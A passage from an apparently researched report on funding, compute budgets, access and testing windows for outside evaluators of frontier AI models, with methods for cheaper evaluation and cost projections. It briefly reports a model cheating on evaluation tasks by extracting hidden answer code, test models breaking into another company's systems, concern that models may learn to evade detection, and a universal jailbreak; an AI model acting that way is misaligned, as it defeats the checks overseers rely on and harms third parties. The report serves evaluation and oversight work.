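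The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%.

The promise would have become less significant even if OpenAI had kept it, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year. A fifth of that is about 21,000, or 1.2% of what the company was using two years later. OpenAI may also have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger. A percentage of each year's compute would have grown with the company, but outsiders would still have needed a way to check it.

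### Outside evaluators and donated compute

Outside evaluators have far less money than developers. In 2024, METR received about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on its hacking tests, sells its services to AI developers and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Both organisations also have to pay for staff and other work out of these sums, so the sums are only an upper limit on what either could spend on compute.

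Free access therefore matters a lot. METR has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and compute credits. For academics, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after a year. At the average price in CLASHarness, $1,000 buys about 340 million tokens, which is plenty for a set of short questions but only enough for 34 agent attempts of 10 million tokens each.

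Closer access can come with conditions. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed both conditions in the report, so readers could take them into account.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark and had access to many of its problems, but its contract with Epoch AI kept the arrangement confidential until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. By then, OpenAI had used the benchmark to advertise o3's abilities. This doesn't show that anyone manipulated the score, but people judging it should have known who had paid for the test.

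Compute donations create a less obvious conflict of interest, because the AI company can decide how much to give. Success rates often rise with the token budget, so a small donation can make a model look less dangerous than it is without anyone tampering with a result. On tests that help sell a model, the company has the opposite incentive and may give more. An evaluator may also worry about losing access to the next model if it publishes a critical report. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them altogether.

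It still seems fair for developers to pay for evaluations, since they profit from the models. If charities or taxpayers buy the tokens at list price instead, they give money to the company being tested, often several times what the computation costs it. Problems arise when the same company also chooses the evaluator, sets the amount and can withdraw the money later.

Companies that want the US Food and Drug Administration to review a new drug usually pay a fee under rules set by Congress, and they don't get it back if the agency turns the drug down. An individual company can't cut the budget for reviewing its own drug, though critics still worry that the agency depends too much on industry money. Frontier AI developers could pay a similar fee to fund evaluation compute, with a public body deciding how to spend it.

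Congress is considering the EPIC Act, which would let companies and philanthropists support NIST's work, including CAISI's, through a new foundation. The Institute for Progress recommends the foundation as a source of money for partnerships and recruiting. But if AI developers became major donors, CAISI could face some of the same pressure as private evaluators.

In the meantime, it would help if evaluators published their token budgets, who supplied them, and whether success was still rising when the budget ran out. But the public can't see CAISI's recent results at all, because in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments.

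### What laws and pledges require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to an obligation to pay for evaluation compute. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to give their evaluation teams adequate compute budgets, including enough for long runs, parallel runs and reruns.

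The code doesn't set a number of tokens or a share of the company's compute, so a lot depends on how "adequate" is interpreted. A budget could reasonably count as adequate if it reaches either the point where the model's performance levels off or the most a realistic attacker could afford.

Signatories also agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they are supposed to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model. The developer then pays for the tokens, but the evaluators still have to pay for staff and any other chips their tests use.

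California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties. It doesn't require them to spend any particular amount on testing.

Members of Congress have proposed going further with a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. According to Transformer, it would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, though they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Developers would presumably pay these auditors, as companies pay the accountants who check their books. Licensing might discourage auditors from going easy on clients, but it wouldn't by itself guarantee them enough compute for a thorough test.

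In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. These audits could be unusually expensive because AI research tasks are long and often need their own chips as well as tokens.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it would let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Neither appears to have said publicly who will pay these evaluators or how much compute they will get. The major developers also joined a voluntary safety pact with the White House that month, but the administration hasn't said how it will monitor them.

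Evaluators working inside a company could use its chips at cost instead of list price, which would make a thorough test much cheaper. They would have to compete for those chips with the company's own teams, as Superalignment did. A written allocation, in chip-hours or as a share of the company's current compute, would give them a firmer claim when a product launch needs the same hardware.

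## How short testing windows limit what compute can do

The testing window is the time an evaluator has to test a model before the developer decides whether to release it. For outside evaluators of recent frontier models, it has usually lasted between a few days and four weeks. Some of the work takes just as long however much compute the evaluator has.

### Serial and parallel time

Extra chips save time when the work consists of separate attempts. ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, has 869 tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results with limits of two hours and six hours of real time. At six hours each, one attempt at every task would take 217 days if the attempts ran one after another, but only six hours with enough chips to run them all at once.

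More chips than that wouldn't help, because a model writes one token at a time and can't react to a command's result until the command has finished. If the model writes v tokens a second and the window lasts t seconds, then

output tokens per attempt ≤ v × t

At 100 tokens a second, two weeks allow about 121 million output tokens.

A developer can spend more to raise v a little, by running fewer attempts on each group of chips, buying chips with faster memory, or using speculative decoding, which at best triples the writing speed. Ten times as much money buys ten times as many attempts, but it makes each attempt far less than ten times faster.

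Some tasks can also be split among several copies of a model, and Anthropic tested Opus 5 this way. The bound then applies to the longest chain of dependent steps. Copies can search a hundred web pages at once, but they save less time in a network attack where each break-in requires a password from the previous one.

### How long a billion tokens take

Some evaluators now allow a billion tokens per attempt. At 35 tokens a second, a model would need about 331 days to write that many. Most of the tokens in a long agent attempt are ones the model reads, however. If it reads r tokens for each one it writes, and the reading takes no time, the attempt lasts

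total tokens / ((1 + r) × v)

With 25 tokens read for each one written, only about 38 million of the billion are output, and the attempt takes about 13 days.

| Tokens read per token written | At 35 tokens a second | At 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 331 days | 116 days |
| 9 | 33 days | 12 days |
| 25 | 13 days | 4.5 days |
| 100 | 3.3 days | 1.1 days |

These times are a little too short, because reading does take time, especially when the system processes a long transcript afresh at each step.

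A published token total is therefore a poor guide to how long an attempt lasted or how much the model wrote. It can also grow for reasons unrelated to the task. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, because its scaffold used more tokens per action with this model. The interface couldn't return several candidate outputs to one request. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish the real time an evaluation took as well as its token budget. Separate totals for input and output tokens would also help.

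### Tools, experiments and people

The model also has to wait for its tools. In AI research tasks, it may need to train a small network to test an idea. If it runs five four-hour experiments and plans each one from the results of the last, the attempt takes at least 20 hours, even if the model writes instantly.

After the attempts finish, people have to check them. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. For the earlier GPT-5.4, human review cut the estimate from about 13 hours to about 6.

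An automated monitor helps METR find cheating, but a larger evaluation still produces more transcripts for people to read. If each transcript takes 20 minutes to review, one person would need more than eight working weeks to review a thousand. Eight reviewers could finish in about a week, but only if the evaluator has eight people who understand the tasks.

Evaluators often need to run a test again after finding a broken task or a better scaffold. If each round takes 13 days, a two-week window allows only one, and a mistake found at the end stays in the results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) argues that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. They can use existing tools to find obvious problems, but may miss abilities that take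 more work to bring out.

### How long the windows are

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects window lengths published in developers' system cards and evaluators' reports. The blogger used an AI model for the search and spot-checked the results. The table shows some of these windows. The last column applies the bound above at 100 tokens a second, running day and night.

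| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time | Most output tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 52 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 60 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 181 million |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 121 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 69 million |
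| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 26 million |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 69 million |

Some entries give how long the evaluator had access to the model, and others give how long the evaluation took. For example, METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, but METR's evaluation took three weeks. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the longest continuous access that OpenAI gave an outside evaluator was between two and three weeks.

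Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes testers complaining in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 fit that account. But the published testing windows don't show a steady decline, since METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024 and later got more. Many evaluators never disclose how long they had, so the published windows may not be typical.

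The decline in testing time since GPT-4 is clearer. TechBriefly (2025) reports that testers had six months with that model and discovered some of its concerning abilities only after two months. None of the windows in the table would have been long enough to discover them. However, today's evaluators start with tests that didn't exist in 2022, so they can check for the same abilities faster.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while quick releases leave less time to run them. When AISI tested early versions of Claude Opus 5, it allowed 100 million tokens per attempt at simulated network attacks. In one, called Doing Life, the model reached step 22 of 23, and AISI thought that higher token limits would probably improve its results.

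If a model writes 35 tokens a second and reads 25 for each one it writes, an attempt of 100 million tokens takes about 31 hours. An attempt lasting three full days could use at most about 236 million tokens. At that rate, an evaluator with the window AISI had for Opus 4.6 couldn't finish a billion-token attempt, whatever its budget.

The EU's Code of Practice says at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Only GPT-5's window in the table comes close, counting from METR's first access to the release. Through an order, the US government asks developers to let officials examine certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to R&D World. The limit had been 90 days, and participation is voluntary.

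### Shared access and usage caps

Evaluators can't always run tests at full speed for the whole window. Axios reports that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer caps the number of requests, so evaluators soon reach the limit and can't run large tests before release.

A cap on tokens per minute limits the number of attempts to

attempts ≤ cap × minutes in the window / tokens per attempt

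METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks. At METR's usual six attempts per task, the tests could use up to 33 billion tokens. Finishing in two weeks would take about 1.6 million tokens a minute, running continuously. If four evaluators had to split a cap of 2 million tokens a minute equally, each would get 500,000, and the same tests would take 45 days. Many attempts end early, so the real requirement is lower, but evaluators also lose time to failures and reruns.

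The developer can raise this kind of limit whenever it wants. For the hypothetical model in the first section, about 27 H100s could process 33 billion tokens in two weeks. A real frontier model may need several times as many chips, but that is still a tiny fraction of the million or more H100-equivalents that the largest developers have. Tight caps on a test of this size therefore seem to result more from how a developer manages access than from a shortage of chips.

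### Whether access matters more than compute

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all arise because companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. On this view, giving evaluators more money would achieve little while the developer decides which version they test, for how long and how fast.

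AISI's experience with GPT-5.5 supports him. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its outside testing had confirmed the fix. But AISI couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). More compute wouldn't have helped without access to that version.

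Evaluators can't answer some questions however much compute they have. METR worries that future models might seem better behaved because they have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional pre-release test can't settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. As with GPT-5, OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

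Better access can replace some compute. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens can estimate its behaviour more accurately than by sampling alone. They think developers can manage most of the risk of leaks by keeping the model on their own servers and restricting what evaluators can do with it.

Chan's argument applies less well to the cost of benchmarks. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before the model is run. A legal right to test models wouldn't lower that price, provide more trained reviewers or make a model write faster.

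Charnock and colleagues note that longer windows also take up developers' staff time and can delay releases, and that the model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluator tests something different from what the public gets. A rule could require developers to wait until evaluators have tested the finished model, but a four-week wait would have taken up more than a third of the 73 days between Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

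Access still seems to limit tests of tens of billions of tokens on closed models before compute does, because developers could easily supply the chips and evaluators can get the models only from them. If access improved, evaluators would probably run short of reviewers next, and billion-token attempts would still be slow.

### Testing during training

Some evaluators want to start testing before a model is finished. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Testing just before release comes too late to prevent that kind of harm.

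Developers already do some of this themselves. Anthropic says it generally tests several snapshots, or saved versions, during training and considers the trend as well as the final result. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added alignment tests that its Astra models must pass before wider use inside the company, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Outside evaluators would have more time if they got access to a model earlier. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release, and gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. With an earlier snapshot, a team could build and debug its tests first, then use the final window to confirm the results. A 13-day attempt would also fit within several months of training, although the snapshot it tested would be 13 days old by the time it finished.

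Tests of early snapshots can be misleading, because a model that hasn't yet learned to use tools well may fail tasks that the finished version can do. And if the results of every test are shared with the developer, the developer may adjust training until the model passes without becoming any safer. So evaluators would need to keep some tests back for the final version.

Testing every snapshot in full multiplies the cost. The example test in the first section uses 30 billion tokens and costs about $21,000 on rented chips. Running it on one snapshot a week for six months would take 26 tests and cost about $550,000, or $2.3 million at the average list price in CLASHarness. A large developer could easily spare the chips. Running a tenth of the test on the first 25 snapshots and the full test on the last would cut the total from 780 billion tokens to 105 billion.

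Staff time is harder to find. METR's process takes at least one to two weeks per model, so repeating it for 26 snapshots would occupy the same team for at least six months to a year. Automated tests could cover most snapshots, and staff could step in when a score jumps or a model does something unexpected.

METR has also begun to work on a schedule that doesn't depend on launches. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, from February to March and from August to October. It proposes that developers work with METR to study incidents inside their companies and assess whether internal agents could do serious harm unnoticed. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit could do similar work if they can stay between launches.

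## How evaluators can learn more from the same compute

Evaluators can save compute by running fewer tasks, repeating them less, ending attempts early, forecasting results they lack the compute to measure, or reusing other people's results. What they lose depends on whether they want to rank models, estimate a model's average success rate, or set an upper bound on risk, which is the highest rate of dangerous behaviour that the evidence can't rule out. Safety decisions often need the upper bound, but researchers have mostly tested these methods on rankings and averages.

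### Fewer tasks

Some tasks reveal much more about a model than others. Item response theory, which testers of people have long used to analyse exams, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. In its simplest form, the chance of success is

P = 1/(1 + e^(b − θ))

Suppose model A has an ability of 0 and model B has an ability of 1.

| Task | Difficulty | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
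|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −4 | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| Hard | 5 | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The medium task separates the models by 24 percentage points, and the other two by only about one point each. In this theory, the information that a task gives about a model's ability is P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of success. This is highest when the model succeeds half the time. About 13 tasks with a 98% success rate give as much information as one task with a 50% success rate.

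Evaluators estimate the tasks' difficulties from the results of models that have already taken the whole test. A new model then attempts only some of the tasks. Its results give an estimate of θ, and the formula predicts how it would have done on the rest.

Running fewer questions works well for tests made up of separate questions. Stanford researchers released HELM, a collection of 42 such tests, in 2022, and running it on 30 models cost about $100,000. Hugging Face reports that a later study kept nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less compute. In a procedure based on that study, evaluators test every model with little compute, then use more only on the leading ones. tinyBenchmarks used item response theory to cut a general knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2% in the average score.

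Agent tests shrink much less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studies eight of them and proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. On the seven benchmarks where this was practical, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which reduces the compute for an evaluation by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3 if every task uses the same amount. Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5. One reason the saving is smaller is that agent tests have few tasks. The eight benchmarks had 45 to 307 each, so a hundredfold cut would leave three at most.

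The filter preserved rankings well, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). Choosing the same number of tasks at random did equally well on Terminal-Bench, which had results from 101 agents. But random selection was less reliable on other benchmarks, and the correlation fell as low as 0.54 on a web browsing test.

Average scores were harder to predict from fewer tasks than rankings were, especially for an agent with an unfamiliar scaffold. When Ndzomga used the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores if the data included similar agents, but only 65% if the scaffold was new. Rankings were still predictable because a new scaffold can raise or lower every agent's score without changing their order.

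Using the filter also requires first running five to ten agents on the full test to find out which tasks to keep. The filter failed on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where only four of 65 tasks were in the middle range.

For a safety programme, the bigger problem is that the filter removes the hardest tasks. These add mostly noise to a ranking, and ranking agents by the hardest tasks alone gave the worst results in the study. But a new dangerous ability is likely to appear first on a task that no earlier model could do. If a model solves five tasks that every earlier model failed, an evaluator who dropped them won't know. Item response theory has a similar weakness, since it assumes that tasks that were hard for earlier models will also be hard for a new one. Ndzomga recommends going back to the full test after a large jump in capability, but an evaluator may need the full test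 to notice the jump.

### Fewer repeats

Evaluators can also keep every task but stop repeating them once the results are clear. AISI released optstop, a tool for this, in August 2026. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains how it works.

After each batch of attempts, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range that should contain the model's true success rate with 97% probability. It does this for each task and for each group of tasks. It then applies two stopping rules:

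- **Precision:** stop when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points.
- **Stabilisation:** stop when the interval has almost ceased to shrink, even if it is still wide.

If a task meets either rule, optstop skips its remaining repeats. If the whole group meets one, it skips every remaining attempt in the group, including those on tasks the model hasn't tried yet.

The intervals for a group come from a hierarchical model, which estimates each task's success rate partly from the other tasks. For pass-or-fail tasks, it assumes

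ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = μ + σ × zᵢ

where pᵢ is the success rate on task i, μ is the typical level for the group, σ is how much the tasks differ, and zᵢ is the position of task i within that spread. Suppose a model passes one task in both of two attempts but usually fails similar tasks. The hierarchical model won't conclude that its success rate on that task is 100%. It will choose a lower figure, and move it towards the task's own results as more attempts come in. This lets optstop combine tasks that have had different numbers of attempts.

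In tests with about 200 tasks and ten repeats of each, optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts. The saving was 59% to 84% for pass-or-fail scores and higher for continuous scores, because each one carries more information. The mean score changed by an average of 0.6 percentage points and by 2.2 at most.

These tests used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, and models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of them involved agents. A programme that makes only a few attempts per task, as METR does with six, also has fewer to cut.

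Adaptive stopping saves compute only on attempts that haven't started. Running the attempts in batches therefore saves compute, but it makes the evaluation last longer. An evaluator with a short testing window may want to run all the attempts at once, but then all the compute is committed by the time the first results arrive.

Stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because a long run of failures looks like a precise result. When optstop estimates a success rate below 1%, it therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval must shrink to 1 percentage point instead of 5.

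The benchmark tests never triggered this safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a true rate of 0.65%. Optstop stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, but continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8% with it. However, this experiment turned the safeguard on for any estimate below 10%. The default threshold is 1%, so an estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it.

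The stabilisation rule also needs more testing. It worked on artificial data, but only with a setting 100 times looser than the default. At the default, it wouldn't have stopped any of the benchmark tests. AISI suggests that evaluators try the tool on their own data before relying on it, first by applying it to a finished evaluation, then by running it in the background of a live one to see what it would have skipped.

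A precise average doesn't tightly bound the rate of rare behaviour. If a model fails all of 910 independent attempts, the evaluator can rule out only success rates above about 1 in 300. Simpler stopping rules can be worse at detecting rare behaviour. *Early Stopping*, a guide to AISI's evaluation software, gives the example of skipping a task's remaining repeats after consistent results. A model with a 5% chance of success fails five times in a row 77% of the time, so a rule that stopped after five failures would usually miss the ability.

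Stopping early is much safer after a success. If the question is whether a model can do a dangerous task at all, one verified success answers it, and the evaluator can use the remaining compute elsewhere.

### Shorter attempts

The outcome of some attempts is clear long before they end. An agent may fix a bug at step 23 and spend 20 more steps checking the fix, or keep trying the same command and getting the same error. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two small predictors on more than 21,000 recorded attempts, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. The predictors use features such as repeated actions, error messages and how long ago the agent last edited a file. As soon as either predictor's confidence is high enough, the program ends the attempt and records the predicted result.

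On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the program saved 26% of the steps and 33% of the input tokens by ending attempts early. Agents' scores changed by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and their ranking hardly changed. Input tokens fell more than steps because the transcript is longest at the end of an attempt.

The method did worse when the predictors had never seen the agent's scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, the saving then fell to 18% of steps, and only 69% of predicted successes were real.

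False failures matter more for safety. In another Terminal-Bench setting, where the agent's model was new to the predictors, they stopped 19% of attempts as failures. About one in ten of those would have succeeded, so about two successes were lost in every 100 attempts. This error may be acceptable in an average score, but one of the lost successes could be the first sign of a dangerous ability.

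The predictors may also go out of date. If earlier agents nearly always failed once they got stuck, the predictors will learn to stop any agent that gets stuck, including a newer one that could recover with another 20 million tokens. A safety programme could avoid this by stopping only predicted successes, since wrongly recording a success makes a model look more dangerous than it is. But this would have saved only 11% of steps on SWE-bench Verified and almost nothing on Toolathlon, the third benchmark in the study.

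### Forecasts of rare behaviour

By the 3/p rule, evaluators need about 30,000 attempts to rule out a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such behaviour from a few hundred queries. They measure how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each query, even if it never gives one. If the answer is a fixed sentence, they can calculate this likelihood in a single pass from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

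Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries most likely to produce a harmful answer. The researchers take the ten queries with the highest probability p of producing one and fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to the number of queries users will send.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. An evaluator could then expect a serious failure after release even if the test produced no harmful answers.

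The method needs far fewer queries than testing until a failure occurs. The main experiments used 100 to 1,000 queries about making dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest probability of failure among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

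These forecasts are best guesses, and an evaluator who treated them as upper bounds would be wrong about a third of the time. A tenfold safety margin would prevent some of these errors, but probably not all of the larger ones.

Even a correct forecast for the worst query doesn't give the total risk. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also combine the probabilities for all the queries.

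The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of query as the evaluator, but attackers change their approach when one fails. The experiments also used short answers from models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. An agent can delete someone's files in many different ways over hundreds of steps, so the probability of any single sentence doesn't measure the risk. The evaluator would have to estimate the risk from repeated attempts, which the method is supposed to avoid.

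### Forecasts of results at high budgets

Evaluators can use a model's performance at small token budgets to estimate how it might perform at larger ones. If the success rate on a set of tasks rises by about 5 percentage points with each doubling of the token budget up to 10 million, an evaluator might extend the trend and predict a further rise of about 12 points at 50 million.

This can work for a benchmark's average score, but not for a single task, where the success rate rises steeply around one token budget. Well below that budget, a model that could do the task with more tokens and a model that never could would both score zero, so no statistical method can use those scores to tell them apart.

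Extrapolation is least reliable where safety programmes most need it, when a new ability appears only at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve harder tasks at large budgets, so a curve fitted to older models could miss the change. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue similarly that when evaluators forecast future models from current ones, nothing guarantees against sharp jumps in capability, and that evaluators had no track record to show their forecasts were accurate. Evaluators may also have few generations of models in which to build that record before models become dangerous.

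Partial scores give some warning before a model can complete a whole task. McFadyen and colleagues score The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, by how many of its 32 steps the model completes. A model that gets from step 10 to step 20 as its budget grows is making progress, even if it never finishes. But the last few steps may be much harder than the earlier ones.

Evaluators can also check a forecast by running a random sample of tasks at the full budget. If a test has 100 tasks and the evaluator gives 10 of them 50 million tokens and the other 90 only 5 million, the average is 9.5 million tokens per attempt, 81% fewer than if every task got the full budget. The sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average score at the full budget. But even if the model fails all ten sampled tasks, it might still be able to solve about a quarter of the full set. The sample would have to be much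 larger to rule out a single dangerous success.

### Shared results

Reusing someone else's results takes almost no compute. Hugging Face describes AI developers, academics, auditors and journalists paying to run overlapping tests on the same models. Most of them publish only a final score, which gives too little detail for others to build on.

A useful record includes the exact version of the model, the scaffold, the instructions, the token budget and the result of each attempt. If it also includes the number of tokens used at each success, other people can draw the capability curve for any smaller budget without running the model. Every Eval Ever, a project of a research group called the EvalEval Coalition, provides a standard format for these records. It comes with programs that convert logs from common evaluation software, including AISI's Inspect, and check that they fit the format.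 Ndzomga suggests a simpler format, a single table with one row for each agent and task.

Sharing expensive test results saves money while keeping all the evidence. It also makes the other methods possible, because both Ndzomga's filter and the predictors in EarlyEval depend on published results from earlier agents. But using a result twice at most halves its cost per use, and Ndzomga's filter often saves more, so Hugging Face seems to overstate the savings when it claims that using each expensive result twice would save more money than every method of shrinking tests combined.

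Evaluators can also share results to tighten an upper bound on how often a behaviour occurs. If three evaluators each make 10,000 attempts and see no case of it, together they can rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. This works only if they test the same version of the model in comparable situations, and if evaluators who did see a case report it too.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to share. A transcript of a successful cyberattack can serve as instructions for another attacker. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety tests, but only if that wouldn't alert malicious people to new ways of causing harm. Published tasks can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then solve them from memory. Confidentiality agreements with developers can stop evaluators from publishing even harmless results.

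Evaluators could still publish token counts and pass-or-fail results, with tasks listed under code names. That would be enough data to estimate task difficulties and capability curves without revealing how any attack works. Evaluators could share full transcripts with a small group of trusted institutes. But outsiders couldn't check whether the hidden tasks measure what the evaluator claims, and a list of the tasks a model passes could still show attackers which model to use.

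### Why the savings don't multiply

Different methods often remove the same attempts, so their savings overlap. The example in the first section has 100 tasks, 10 repeats, 3 settings and 10 million tokens per attempt, or 30 billion tokens in total. Suppose the model always passes 30 tasks, always fails another 30, and passes each of the remaining 40 half the time.

Assume that an evaluator can save compute in three ways:

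- **Fewer tasks:** run only the 40 mixed tasks.
- **Fewer repeats:** stop after three attempts at the 60 consistent tasks, but make all ten at the mixed ones.
- **Shorter attempts:** save half the tokens on consistent tasks, where the result is soon clear, and a tenth on mixed ones.

| Method | Tokens needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation | 30 billion | none |
| Fewer tasks only | 12 billion | 60% |
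| Fewer repeats only | 17.4 billion | 42% |
| Shorter attempts only | 19.8 billion | 34% |
| All three, if the savings multiplied | 4.6 billion | 85% |
| All three in practice | 10.8 billion | 64% |

Combining the methods reduces the evaluation's compute by a factor of 2.8, rather than the 6.5 obtained by multiplying their separate savings. Once the evaluator has dropped the consistent tasks, the rule for fewer repeats saves nothing more, because the remaining tasks need all ten attempts. Shorter attempts save only a tenth.

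The smaller evaluation would probably be good enough to rank the model against others. To look for new dangerous abilities, the evaluator would have to restore the 30 tasks that the model always fails, with all their repeats and no early stopping. That adds 9 billion tokens and brings the total to 19.8 billion, so the reduction in tokens falls to 34%.

Alternatively, the evaluator could keep the original total budget and use the 19.2 billion tokens saved by all three methods on those 30 tasks. That would be enough, for example, for 12 attempts at each task with 50 million tokens per attempt, five times the original limit. If the model failed all 12 attempts at a task, the evaluator could rule out a success rate above about 22% on that task at the 50-million-token limit.

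## Projected evaluation compute from 2026 to 2036

A 2.8-fold saving, as in the last example, happens only once, while the tasks worth testing keep getting longer. Whether evaluators can keep up until 2036 depends on how fast attempts grow compared with budgets and token prices:

**attempts affordable = budget / (price per token × tokens per attempt)**

The projection below is original arithmetic with this formula. Its growth rates come from published work, but the forecast itself doesn't.

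At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, an attempt that uses a billion tokens costs $1,000, so an evaluator with $1 million at the end of 2026 could make 1,000 attempts, about as many as METR makes per model. That price is between the $0.69 in the rented-chip example and the $2.94 average in CLASHarness. Epoch AI originally allowed a billion tokens per attempt for most of MirrorCode, which includes tasks that would take a person weeks. Most tasks in existing suites need far fewer tokens, but new abilities are likely to appear on the longest tasks.

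### How fast attempts grow

If the time horizon doubles every d months, it doubles 12/d times a year. By the power law that links tokens to task length, each doubling multiplies the tokens by 2ᵇ. Evaluators who lengthen their tasks as fast as the horizon grows therefore need

2^(12b/d)

times as many tokens per attempt each year. With AISI's range of 0.7 to 1.0 for b, a doubling time of four months gives yearly growth of 4.3 to 8 times. A doubling time of seven months gives 2.3 to 3.3 times.

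| Estimate of the doubling time | Value | Yearly growth in tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models from 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 2.3 to 3.3 times |
| AISI, hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 3.5 to 5.9 times |
| METR, since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 5.1 to 10 times |
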